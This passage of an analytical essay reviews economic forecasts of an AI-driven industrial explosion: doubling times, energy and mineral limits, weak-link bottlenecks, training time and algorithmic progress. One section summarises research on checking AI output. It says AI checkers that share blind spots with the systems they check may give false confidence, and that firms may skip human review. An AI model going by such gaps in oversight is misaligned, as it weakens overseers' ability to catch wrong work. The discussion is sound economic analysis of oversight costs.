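Davidson and Hadshar published their note, which they call rough, in May 2025, before Binder's series. They divide the process into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots take over the physical work, and eventually very small machines build things at or near the scale of atoms.

They think the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would become roughly twice as productive with an AI watching and advising them, better-run firms would triple output, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. This looks too high. Part 3 of Binder's series finds that a plant near the top of its industry makes only about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. He attributes about a third of the spread in productivity between plants to things AI could fix, such as management.

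For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar compare the capital in American factories with what it produces in a year. They report $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of output for 2022, but these must be trillions. In the official data behind Binder's calculation, all private equipment and structures total about $27 trillion, which is 5,000 times $5.4 billion.

Their formula is also inverted. It divides yearly output by capital, which gives 0.5, but the doubling time is capital divided by yearly output, or about 2.1 years. They make the same mistake in the formula for a second estimate, based on how soon a robot would earn back its cost. Their worked examples use the correct ratio in both cases, so the mistake doesn't affect their conclusions.

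Davidson and Hadshar reduce the doubling time from two years to about one by assuming that AI management would make factories two to four times as productive. Binder reaches a similar figure without this assumption, and he includes the mines and power stations that supply the factories, so his estimate is better. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague, Constantin Arnscheidt, with suggesting the approach.

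### How fast growth could become

Binder's one-year figure is based on production methods designed around human workers. In Part 3 he lets the methods change, using only technology that exists or once existed, and gets doubling times of four to eight months. Some of the savings come from not building offices, and others from using cheaper, less durable equipment. A machine designed to last 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year, because the economy would be a billion times larger by the end of the machine's life.

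American production methods from 1947 would let an automated economy grow more than twice as fast as those of 2017. Between those years, businesses replaced workers with expensive machinery, which makes sense when labour is costly but slows growth in an economy where machines have to reproduce themselves. Binder is most confident about the savings from removing offices and other things that only people need, and less sure about the rest.

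Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate because manufacturers get better with practice. An experience curve shows how much unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. In the estimates they collect for various industries, costs halve after one to ten doublings, and they guess that robots would need one to five. Halving the cost of robots doubles the rate at which they can multiply.

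Suppose it takes three doublings to halve the cost, and the first three take a year each. The next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. However many doublings follow, the total time stays under six years, so the model gives infinite output by then, much like the chip economy. The choice of three comes from research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on how much extra research effort it takes to raise productivity across the economy, so it is weak evidence about robot production.

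Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate how quickly machines could double. Some bacteria double within hours, but they are too simple to build an economy. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days, while rats take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore take days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time for machines.

They also check whether robots could start doubling that fast before filling the planet. If each robot drew 100 watts, like a human body, 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power 10^14 robots. That is a billion times the roughly 100,000 humanoid robots that exist. If costs halved with every three doublings in the number of robots, the doubling time would fall a thousandfold, from a year to a few hours. Their most optimistic curve gives a doubling time of less than a second, which shows how unreliable this kind of extrapolation is.

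The main problem is that humanoid robots are new, while factories and power stations already exist. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that other equipment could hold robots back. If the calculation starts instead from the world's present energy use, about 18 trillion watts, the same share of sunlight allows only about 550-fold growth, and the doubling time falls about eightfold, to six weeks.

Energy also limits how fast an automated economy can double. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that a solar-powered factory cannot double faster than its panels can collect the energy needed to make more panels. In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a minimal solar system with thin panels that last only a year. Even with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system takes about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it. After allowing for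 its factories and for delays, it could double in about 16 days. The design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and Binder thinks robots and chips may be harder to speed up than energy.

### Minerals, oil and heat

Metal shortages would slow growth less than one might expect, because mining is only about 1% of output and the economy can afford much more expensive ore. Copper is the most worrying of the widely used metals. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's equipment and buildings would require mining roughly as much copper as has been mined in all of history. Binder estimates that this would raise the capital needed per tonne by 40%. In an economy ten times as large, the capital needed per tonne would be more than three times today's level, and miners would be getting close to ore with only 0.1% copper. Below that concentration,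 copper no longer forms separate grains, and extracting it takes at least a hundred times as much energy.

Manufacturers can replace copper with aluminium in most electrical equipment, and aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. Binder concludes that scarcer minerals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings. Gold may be a bigger problem, since one reader calculated that extracting as much gold and silver from ordinary rock as is produced today would cost more than the whole economy produces. Higher prices would encourage people to use less, but electronics would still need some gold.

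Oil is a more immediate problem. Binder estimates that 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Doubling the world's capital with present methods would take 700 to 1,000 billion, and multiplying it by five would take at least 2,500 billion. Gas would last longer and coal longer still, but burning so much of either would do enormous damage to the climate.

The alternative is to run everything on electricity from solar or nuclear power. With plants running day and night and all output reinvested, solar power with four hours of battery storage gives a doubling time of 1.9 years at 2023 costs, or 1.5 years at the costs projected for 2030. Nuclear power gives about 1.4 years at either set of costs. Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of storage isn't enough, so the solar figures are optimistic.

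These figures are much slower than the 12 months in the earlier table, where Binder allows for more expensive energy simply by doubling the capital needed for mining and fuel. He also reports the effects of electricity and consumption separately in his August article. If half of output went to consumption, the solar economy would take three to four years to double, not counting construction delays. That is still many times faster than today's economy, but much slower than doubling every year.

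Shulman estimates that covering the Earth, including platforms on the oceans, with solar panels as efficient as the best laboratory cells would provide about a thousand times as much energy as people now use. Costs would rise as the panels spread to less sunny and less convenient places.

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. At 100 times today's consumption, the heat from nuclear or fossil power would come to about 3.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, close to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would reach that level in less than seven years. Solar power largely avoids this problem, because most of the sunlight it captures would have warmed the planet anyway, although dark panels absorb more than pale desert. But at that rate, energy use would reach even Shulman's thousandfold increase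 in about ten years.

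## The case that work left to people would hold growth back

In Binder's calculation, machines do every job in the economy. If people still had to do some essential part of the work, output could grow only as fast as they could do more of it. Economists call such tasks bottlenecks or "weak links". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that they explain most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts.

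### Weak links

Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) accepts that machines might one day do every task a person can, and that growth might then speed up. But it points out that American growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. Those years brought electric light, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, suggests the economy may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2%.

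Like Shulman, Jones uses computers as his main example. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. A person still decides which matrix to invert, even though the computer inverts it in an instant.

The economist Michael Kremer made the general argument in 1993. He named it after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger and would have done so even if its engines had been better.

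Jones and Tonetti build this into a model of the whole economy. Within any one task, a machine can replace a person completely, and firms use whichever is cheaper. But one task is a poor substitute for another. Extra welding, for example, does not make up for missing wiring. The model's results depend almost entirely on how poorly tasks substitute for each other.

### How well one task can replace another

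The elasticity of substitution applies to tasks as well as to machines and workers. At 0.5, when the price of one input rises by 1% relative to another, firms use 0.5% less of it relative to the other. At zero, firms use inputs in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels whatever they cost. At one or above, an unlimited supply of a single task would make output unlimited.

For equally important tasks, the usual formula is

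output = [average of x^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where x is the amount of each task relative to where it started and σ is the elasticity. At σ = 0.5 both exponents are −1, and output is simply 1 divided by the average of 1/x.

Suppose an economy has 20 tasks and 100 workers, with five on each task. Machines take over 19 of the tasks and can do unlimited amounts of them, while people still do the last one, 5% of the total. If the tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, output depends only on the scarcest task. If the five workers on that task stay and the other 95 stop working, output does not rise. If all 95 join them, the last task expands 20-fold, and so does output.

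Output can grow more at an elasticity of 0.5. The 19 automated tasks contribute nothing to the average of 1/x, so output is 20 times the last task's x. With five workers on that task, x is 1 and output rises 20-fold. With all 100 workers on it, x is 20 and output rises 400-fold. The table gives the limits for other cases, including the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use.

| Tasks left to people | Workers | Fixed proportions | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 |
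|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Stay where they are | 1× | 3.6× | 20× |
| 5% | All move to the remaining tasks | 20× | 72× | 400× |
| 20% | Stay where they are | 1× | 2.0× | 5× |
| 20% | All move to the remaining tasks | 5× | 10× | 25× |
| 50% | Stay where they are | 1× | 1.3× | 2× |
| 50% | All move to the remaining tasks | 2× | 2.7× | 4× |

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3 for two reasons. First, studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, and the figure for tasks should be lower. This is because firms can respond to higher wages by handing whole tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. Second, they find that the share of American business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, while computing power grew enormously.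 An elasticity below one would produce this pattern. But those computers could do only a few kinds of task, so the evidence supports a low elasticity but doesn't show how many tasks AI would leave to people.

When the elasticity of substitution is low, even extreme automation has a small effect on output. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, and an unlimited free supply of it would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, or 0.9% at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider a case where machines do unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output. At an elasticity of 0.3, this would raise output by just under a fifth.

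In that last result, the displaced office workers stay idle. If they all moved into manual jobs instead and doubled the amount of manual work, with the stock of machines and buildings unchanged, the same formula would give a rise of about 48%. This is still modest next to annual doubling, but it is two and a half times the original figure.

### One human task in 20

In reply to the bottleneck argument, Binder argues that if people must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He expects that by then AI could probably do the last task too.

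The table supports his arithmetic, and he has assumed the case least favorable to his argument, since any elasticity above zero would allow more than 20-fold growth. But 20-fold growth requires that the freed workers be able to do the remaining work. If only a tenth of the 95 displaced workers could learn the last task, the number doing it would rise from 5 to 14.5, and with fixed proportions output could rise only 2.9-fold.

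Jones and Tonetti give examples of work likely to stay human for decades, including sitting with a confused dementia patient through the night, running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal. Many people could learn to help in a kindergarten within months, but an electrician trains for years. The paper also assumes that Moravec's paradox applies, meaning that tasks that are easy for people, such as walking and seeing, tend to be hard for machines. If that pattern holds, much of the leftover work would be the kind most adults can do, which favours Binder's position.

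The remaining share also has to be small, and Binder's figure of one in 20 is an illustration, not an estimate. As in the example of the bearings, an economy that doubles every year reaches a 20-fold limit after 4.3 years. If a fifth of the work stayed human, the economy would reach a fivefold limit after 2.3 years, and if half did, it would reach a twofold limit after one year. The share also has to be measured by labour rather than by the number of tasks. If one task in 20 already occupied a third of the workforce, the economy could grow only threefold.

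So the reply holds only if the work left to people is small in amount and doesn't need rare skills. Binder's expectation that AI would master the last tasks within those four years or so is a guess, though a safer one if AI has just learned the other 95%.

### What the weak-link model predicts

Jones and Tonetti base their forecasts on estimates of past automation. They had ChatGPT list essential tasks in several industries and judge, decade by decade, how far each industry had automated them. By this measure, American private businesses had automated about a third of their tasks by 1950 and 81% by 2023. The productivity of machines grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people doing tasks by hand. If businesses had stopped automating more tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the later growth in productivity would not have happened.

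Most growth therefore came from moving tasks from workers who improve slowly to machines that improve quickly. The model carries this forward and adds a feedback loop in which automation speeds up research, which speeds up automation. They run it with two settings:

- If AI continues the pattern of private business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend.
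- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people.

In both cases, if people permanently keep 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work.

The slower forecast sits very close to the edge of something quite different. Whether growth eventually settles or explodes depends on a single number, which Jones and Tonetti approximate as

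(0.5 + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3

where the automation rate is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Above 1, growth explodes. With the measured rate of 1.7% the result is 0.98, and a rate of 1.75% would be enough to cross the line. ChatGPT's judgements of what factories did in 1950 are nowhere near that precise. The next few decades would look much the same on either side of the line, so this matters little for the forecast to 2060, but it makes the long-run result close to a coin toss.

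Halving the automation rate also changes the historical result, lowering the minimum gap between machines and people from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti label the paper preliminary, and its forecasts have changed since an earlier version, which put the gain by 2060 at 19%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply written after a talk by Jones, quotes 13% growth by 2040 for the fastest case. The blog's author expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider.

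The model also differs from Binder's in its assumption about investment, which is unrelated to weak links. Jones and Tonetti hold investment at 20% of output. Their economy starts with capital worth 2.5 years of output, so this investment adds 8% a year to the capital stock while wear removes 5%, leaving growth of 3%. If owners reinvested all output, the stock would grow by 35%. A fixed 20% is sensible while workers are scarce and extra machines earn little, but it is much harder to defend once machines do nearly all the work, because the return on building more of them would no longer fall in the same way.

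### If machines can do every essential task

In *We Won’t be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) asks where the economy ends up if computers can do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and computing resources keep growing without limit. For physical work, these resources include the energy and equipment the computers control.

He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, and its price stays within bounds.

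Restrepo proves that machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. If only people did some bottleneck task, that task would become more and more valuable as the rest of the economy grew. The computing needed to do it would cost a finite amount, so using computers would eventually be worth the cost.

From then on, human work only adds to what machines produce. In the simplest case,

output = A × (computing + human work)

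where A is a constant, and human work is measured by the computing it saves. Say that all human work is worth 100 units of computing. With 100 units of actual computing, people account for half of output. With 10,000 units, they account for about 1%, and doubling the computing almost doubles output.

Wages stop rising with output, because nobody pays a worker more than the cost of the computing that would replace them. Restrepo shows that total wages would still be at least as high as before AI, since workers could otherwise go back to producing among themselves without it. This argument is weaker if workers would have to compete with machines for land or energy.

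Restrepo's result supports Binder's side of the dispute. People might go on running hotels, designing and performing indefinitely, but he concludes that this leftover work "does not hinder growth." Jones and Tonetti do not really contradict him, because growth explodes in their model too when machines can do every task. They differ from him over whether some essential task will always be beyond machines, a possibility Restrepo rules out by assumption.

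His main defence of the assumption concerns work that seems to need a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist as skilled as the best in the world, available at any hour and never tired, and doubts that people would insist on a human. This is persuasive for therapy and medicine, where people mostly want the result, but less so for professional sport, where audiences pay to see people compete. If spectators would pay ever more for that as they grew richer, sport would count as a bottleneck under his own definition, and the conclusion would no longer follow.

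The theorem also describes where the economy is heading without showing how long it would take to get close, which could be ten years or two hundred. When AI also does scientific research in the model, output grows faster than computing, but at a steady rate rather than explosively. If computing grew by 20% a year and ideas became harder to find at a rate that halved the benefit to science, output would grow by 30% a year. Restrepo takes the growth of computing as given, so his model doesn't show how fast an economy could build the machines, which Binder calculates.

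### Checking the machines' work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the bottleneck will be checking AI's work. As AI systems do more with less instruction, someone has to confirm that they did the right thing. The cost of doing a task by machine falls rapidly, but checking it takes human attention, which does not become cheaper. The share of AI work that people can afford to check therefore limits how much of it is worth having.

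Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of people who can check AI's work to shrink. Experts learn their trade by doing routine junior work, which companies automate first, and senior staff turn their knowledge into training data for their replacements. They warn that using one AI system to check another could create false confidence, since the two may share blind spots and agree when both are wrong.

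Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, include checking in a formal model, which makes the size of the limit easy to see. Producing a unit by hand takes one hour. Producing it with AI takes some computing and v hours of human review and correction. When machines do a fraction a of the tasks,

human hours per unit = 1 − (1 − v) × a

Full automation can reduce the human time needed for each hour of work only to v, the fraction of an hour spent on review. If review takes three minutes for each hour of work replaced, v is 0.05 and the same workforce can oversee 20 times as much output. This matches the result in Binder's example of one task in 20, and it depends on the same conditions: people must be able to move into reviewing, and v must be small. Companies that run many AI agents can measure v directly.

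Some kinds of work could need very little checking by people. A program can check a formal mathematical proof, and a gauge can check whether a bearing is the right size. Buyers can also test a sample instead of every item. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first AI products to sell widely, such as chatbots and image generators, were ones whose results people could judge in seconds. But it may take years to learn whether a legal strategy or a ten-year research programme was good. Checking therefore looks like a more serious limit on advice and research than on steel production.

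Companies may also skip the checking. Catalini and colleagues think many will, because a company keeps the profit from unchecked work while other people bear much of the risk. They fear a "Hollow Economy" in which recorded output rises sharply but much of it fails to do what people wanted. On their account, a shortage of checkers would slow measured growth only if customers, insurers or courts insisted on the checks.

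### Expensive services and cheap goods

Even if factories no longer needed people, the services people still provided could grow slowly. A teacher today can look after about as many small children as a teacher could a century ago, yet earns far more, because schools must compete for staff with industries where productivity has risen. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. As goods become cheaper, services that only people can provide take up a growing share of spending, and the economy's overall growth rate falls towards theirs.

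Binder accepts all this but replies that factories can still multiply. An automated economy can build machine tools and power stations whether or not AI can replace doctors, lawyers and babysitters. He measures growth by physical output and does not try to convert it into inflation-adjusted gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces. Jones and Tonetti's results concern GDP, which can diverge enormously from physical output.

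Suppose people spend 80% of their money on goods and 20% on human services, with an elasticity of 0.5 between the two. Factories then raise the output of goods 100-fold, while the amount of services stays the same. Relative to goods, services become 10,000 times as expensive, and they now take 96% of spending. How much the economy has grown depends on the prices used to add up the two:

| Prices used | Growth in total output |
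|---|---|
| Prices before the change | 80-fold |
| Prices updated continually along the way | 4.8-fold |
| Prices after the change | 4% |

American statisticians regularly update the prices they use, so official GDP would be close to the middle row. It could never rise more than fivefold, however many more goods the factories made. If goods doubled every year, the 100-fold increase would take about 6.6 years. GDP would grow by an average of 27% a year over that time, quickly at first and then hardly at all. It would show a short boom, even though production of goods such as tanks and power stations kept doubling.

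The better measure depends on the question. Binder argues that military strength, jobs and material abundance depend on how much an economy builds, and he is right at least about military strength. Prices also matter for how well off people feel, because someone who has plenty of cars but cannot find a carer for a parent gains little from another car.

Measuring growth by physical output instead of GDP answers the bottleneck argument only where the work left to people is work that physical production doesn't need, as a steel mill doesn't need babysitters. If the tasks left to people include maintaining chip-making equipment or commissioning power stations, physical output would stall along with GDP.

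### Slow adoption

Powerful technologies have usually taken decades to spread. Esposito and Zhang note that factories switched to electric motors only gradually, as firms redesigned buildings and production around them. In their simulations of employment, a sudden improvement in AI cuts the hours that firms hire by 4.6%, but the same improvement spread over seven years cuts them by only about a quarter of a percent at the lowest point.

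Binder replies that slow adoption can postpone an industrial explosion but not prevent it. A few years of delay matter little compared with the uncertainty over whether AI able to do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He adds that people took up generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. He expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labour than like cars, which needed roads and filling stations.

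This answer works well if adoption is a single delay before everything changes, but poorly if firms keep automating a small share of their remaining tasks each year, because growth is then slow throughout. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, people still do 19% of the tasks in private business. Cutting that to 5% would take nearly 80 years at the historical rate of 1.7% a year, and about 32 years at the computer industry's rate of 4.2%. Binder assumes that AI which can do one remaining job can do nearly all of them, so the last tasks would be automated at about the same time. There is no example of this in past automation, but past machines were each built for particular tasks.

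### Restriction by law

Governments could also hold growth back on purpose. They could ban automated factories, tax them heavily, or require a person to approve certain decisions. Requiring human approval creates a task that no improvement in AI can remove.

Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out but thinks a complete stop would be very hard to maintain. If one American state banned the robots, factories would open in neighboring states. If the United States held back while China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to hold back, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology. In Moorhouse's interview, Binder argues that competition makes restraint unstable, and that doubling roughly every year would be possible even under heavy regulation.

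A country with 1% of the world's industrial output that doubled its output every year would match the present output of the whole world in under seven years. But if a few allied countries controlled the supply of advanced chips or the machines that make them, a small country could not start growing this way without access to that supply. Restraint on automation would then last as long as those allies stayed united and nobody else learned to make the chips or machines.

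## Whether copying removes training time

How long people keep the last tasks depends partly on how fast machines can learn new ones. Copying lets millions of AI workers benefit from the same training, but a developer still has to pay for that training, find material for it and wait for it to finish.

### One training run and one upbringing

One way to compare a model's training with a person's upbringing is to count operations. Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, which comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP over 20 years. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 800 times as much.

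Copying spreads a model's training computation over many workers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers. One digital worker is the amount of AI work that matches one person's working day on tasks the AI can do. Divided among 7 million workers, Grok 4's training comes to about 20 hours of brain-equivalent computation each. This is only an illustration, since it combines one company's model with another's hardware. The table shows how the result changes with the brain estimate and the number of workers, using the ends of Epoch AI's range.

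| Brain's computation | Upbringings in one training run | Each worker's share, 400,000 workers | 7 million workers | 300 million workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 80,000 | 4 years | 83 days | 46 hours |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 800 | 14 days | 20 hours | 28 minutes |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 8 | 3.5 hours | 12 minutes | 17 seconds |

Even the largest share, four years, is well short of 20. A large training run can come to little time per worker when it is divided among millions. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts GPT-4's training at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would be 50 minutes for each of 7 million workers. A commenter in the forum discussion *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* guesses 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a leading 2026 model, which would be about 52 hours each.

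The comparison looks worse for AI in terms of energy. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* estimates that the training run used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A brain uses about 20 watts of power, which adds up to about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over 20 years. The training run therefore used as much energy as nearly 90,000 brains use in that time. Divided among 7 million workers, the training energy comes to only 44 kilowatt-hours each.

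These calculations are incomplete for both the AI and the human. Epoch AI bases its Grok 4 figures on public statements by xAI that it calls vague, and the figures cover one training run without the experiments that came before it. Epoch AI estimates that only about 44% of OpenAI's computing power runs models for users, while the rest goes to training and experiments. The human figure leaves out evolution, which has already given a newborn's brain much of its structure. Above all, the same amount of computation doesn't necessarily produce the same amount of learning. Grok 4's training used as many operations as 800 human upbringings, but the model still couldn't do many things that an ordinary 20-year-old can.

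### Why a new model still takes months

Developers have to train a model with new abilities before anyone can copy it. Training takes months, and Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020.

A developer could in principle train one model for many years. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, explain why this would be a mistake. Suppose a company has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a certain date. If it starts later, it can buy better chips and use better methods, but it has less time to train. When chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of L years delivers useful computation in proportion to

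L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Cutting a month from a two-year run removes 1/24 of the training time. The cut is worth making if a month of progress improves chips and methods by more than 1/24.

Epoch AI's later update assumes that each year training methods improve threefold and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. The natural logarithms of those numbers are 1.10 and 0.30, so g is 1.40 and the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the trends, Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training times keep growing, leading runs will reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could fall between August 2025 and September 2029.

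Competition limits how long a training run should last, since a rival who starts later with better tools can overtake a company that trains for too long. Faster progress shortens this limit. If methods stopped improving and only chips got better, runs of up to 3.3 years would be worthwhile. If methods improved tenfold a year, the best length would fall to 4.6 months.

The calculation also assumes that a company can't change its methods during a run. In a revision from May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues let the company add better chips during the run as its budget grows, which gives a limit of 10.2 months with their original 2022 growth rates. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tests the theory against actual runs. According to a reply defending the theory, developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and customers they lose by releasing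 late, but a limit of about a year should still roughly hold. That seems right, and the exact figure hardly matters for economic growth, because a run happens only once per model, whether it takes six months or 14, and copies of the previous model keep working in the meantime.

### What a new copy doesn't know

Although a new copy has extensive knowledge of accounting, it has no information about the firm whose accounts it will keep, such as which customers always pay late or why the warehouse counts its stock twice. A human recruit also starts without this information, but learns it over a few months and remembers it.

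Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience without losing earlier knowledge. Language models mostly lack it, because their parameters stay fixed once training ends. Developers can train a model further on new material, but this may damage its older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

The systems that companies use in 2026 work around this, most simply by putting the relevant information into the model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Several developers offer windows of a million tokens. Epoch AI estimates that a person thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so a million-token window holds roughly four days of experience, while a working year of 250 days comes to 60 million tokens.

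A copy can also write notes to itself and search the firm's documents, which greatly extends its memory if it records the right things and later searches for them. Notes work well for facts, such as a list of late-paying customers, but poorly convey skills, such as a negotiator's sense of when to stop talking. To teach a copy that kind of skill, the firm may have to train its own version of the model and then check that the training hasn't damaged the model's other abilities.

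If models did learn on the job, copying would become much more powerful. Epoch AI suggests that millions of digital workers could learn from their work in parallel and share what they found out. In one day, 7 million of them would gain as much experience as one person gets in 28,000 working years. They could share it most quickly by circulating written notes. Developers could also use records of the work to train the next model, which takes longer but can teach skills that nobody knows how to put into words. A third method is to let each copy adjust its own parameters and then average the changes. This is easiest when the copies start out identical, but it can go wrong when their lessons conflict.

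The 28,000 years are less useful than they sound, because thousands of copies that answer the same customer question learn much the same thing, and no number of copies can find out in a week whether a coat of paint lasts ten years. Firms will also object to sharing what their systems learn. A bank that teaches its AI system to spot bad loans would rather not teach its competitors, so many of the most valuable lessons may never be shared. Sharing would also spread false lessons as easily as true ones.

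### How much data learning takes

People learn from far less data than models do, which researchers call better sample efficiency. At Epoch AI's rate for human thought, someone awake for 16 hours a day thinks about 3.5 billion tokens in 20 years. When GPT-5's predecessors were new, developers were already training models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, about 3,000 times as many.

That ratio is crude because it counts a person's own thoughts as data but leaves out everything they see and touch. It also doesn't account for how much more a model learns, since no person learns dozens of languages and most of medicine and law. Still, the gap is too large for these adjustments to close.

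The gap makes little difference for much office work, because the training text already exists and one round of training serves every copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year and now contain trillions of items. This growth may not last. The forum commenter who guessed at 2026 training compute expects a 2028 model to need 4.5 times more data than developers will have.

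Sample efficiency matters much more where few examples exist. Perhaps a few hundred people in the world know how to repair a certain type of chip-making machine, and most of what they know isn't in any manual. A model that needs thousands of examples of each fault can't learn the job from so few people, however much computing power its developer has. Forethought similarly says that data on physical tasks are expensive to gather, while offices routinely produce documents, meeting notes and perhaps screen recordings.

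Earlier research cited in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that sample efficiency doubled every 5 to 18 months on several benchmarks. At those rates, closing a 3,000-fold gap would take about 11.5 doublings, or 5 to 17 years, but progress on benchmarks may not carry over to repairing machines. However, a trained model doesn't start a new job from nothing and can often learn a simple task from a handful of examples, so the 3,000-fold figure is closer to a worst case.

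### Skills that pass from one robot to another

Robots of the same design can share software, but a skill is harder to transfer to a robot with different arms or to use in an unfamiliar building.

In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a model called π0.5 to do household chores. The training data included about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled robots with arms working in around 100 homes, equal to ten weeks of full-time work for one person. These recordings made up 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest included recordings of other kinds of robot, and images and text from the web. A robot running the model could put dishes in a sink or make a bed in homes it had never entered, though it often made mistakes. When the company left out the data from other kinds of robot, the robot did noticeably worse.

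Performance in new homes also improved as the company trained the model on more homes. With about 100, the model did roughly as well as one trained in the test homes. If this holds for other work, a robot wouldn't need separate training for each building. It may not hold for construction or plumbing, because building sites vary more than kitchens do and plumbing is harder than tidying.

Google DeepMind reported the same year that skills could transfer between very different robots. Its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model learned some tasks only on a two-armed tabletop robot and could then do them on a humanoid. Physical Intelligence also let a later model, π*0.6, practise and learn from corrections, which roughly halved its failures on some of the hardest tasks. Together, these experiments make it likely that robots can share much of their training. They are much weaker evidence that a robot can work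 all day in an unfamiliar place without help, since the developers chose the tasks and ran the tests.

### How fast training is improving

Better methods let developers reach the same performance with less computation. Estimates of the yearly gain range from threefold to 60-fold, and all have wide error margins.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a sixfold fall a year. The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the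 evidence and gives ranges for the first two studies.

| Estimate | Stage of training | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Initial training | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly initial training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, median result | Initial and later training | 16-fold | 2 to 30,000 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Initial and later training | 60-fold | 2 to 30,000 |

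Unlike the other two, MIRI took a series of scores on a combined benchmark and measured how quickly the least training used to reach each score fell between 2023 and 2025. This is the speed at which other developers catch up with an existing ability. They have the advantage of distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation can't produce an ability that no model has yet, so MIRI's figures shouldn't be used to predict when AI will learn new kinds of work.

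These estimates also rest on little data. The 30,000-fold result is for a single score and is based on only six models. In the comments on the full post, one critic attributed the high figures to two models whose developers had used unusually large amounts of computation. Removing both lowered the weighted average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold, and he withdrew the claim. He still thought the method was unreliable, but his own forecast for the following year implied a nearly 13-fold reduction. MIRI's overall guess is 20-fold, with a range of 2 to 200.

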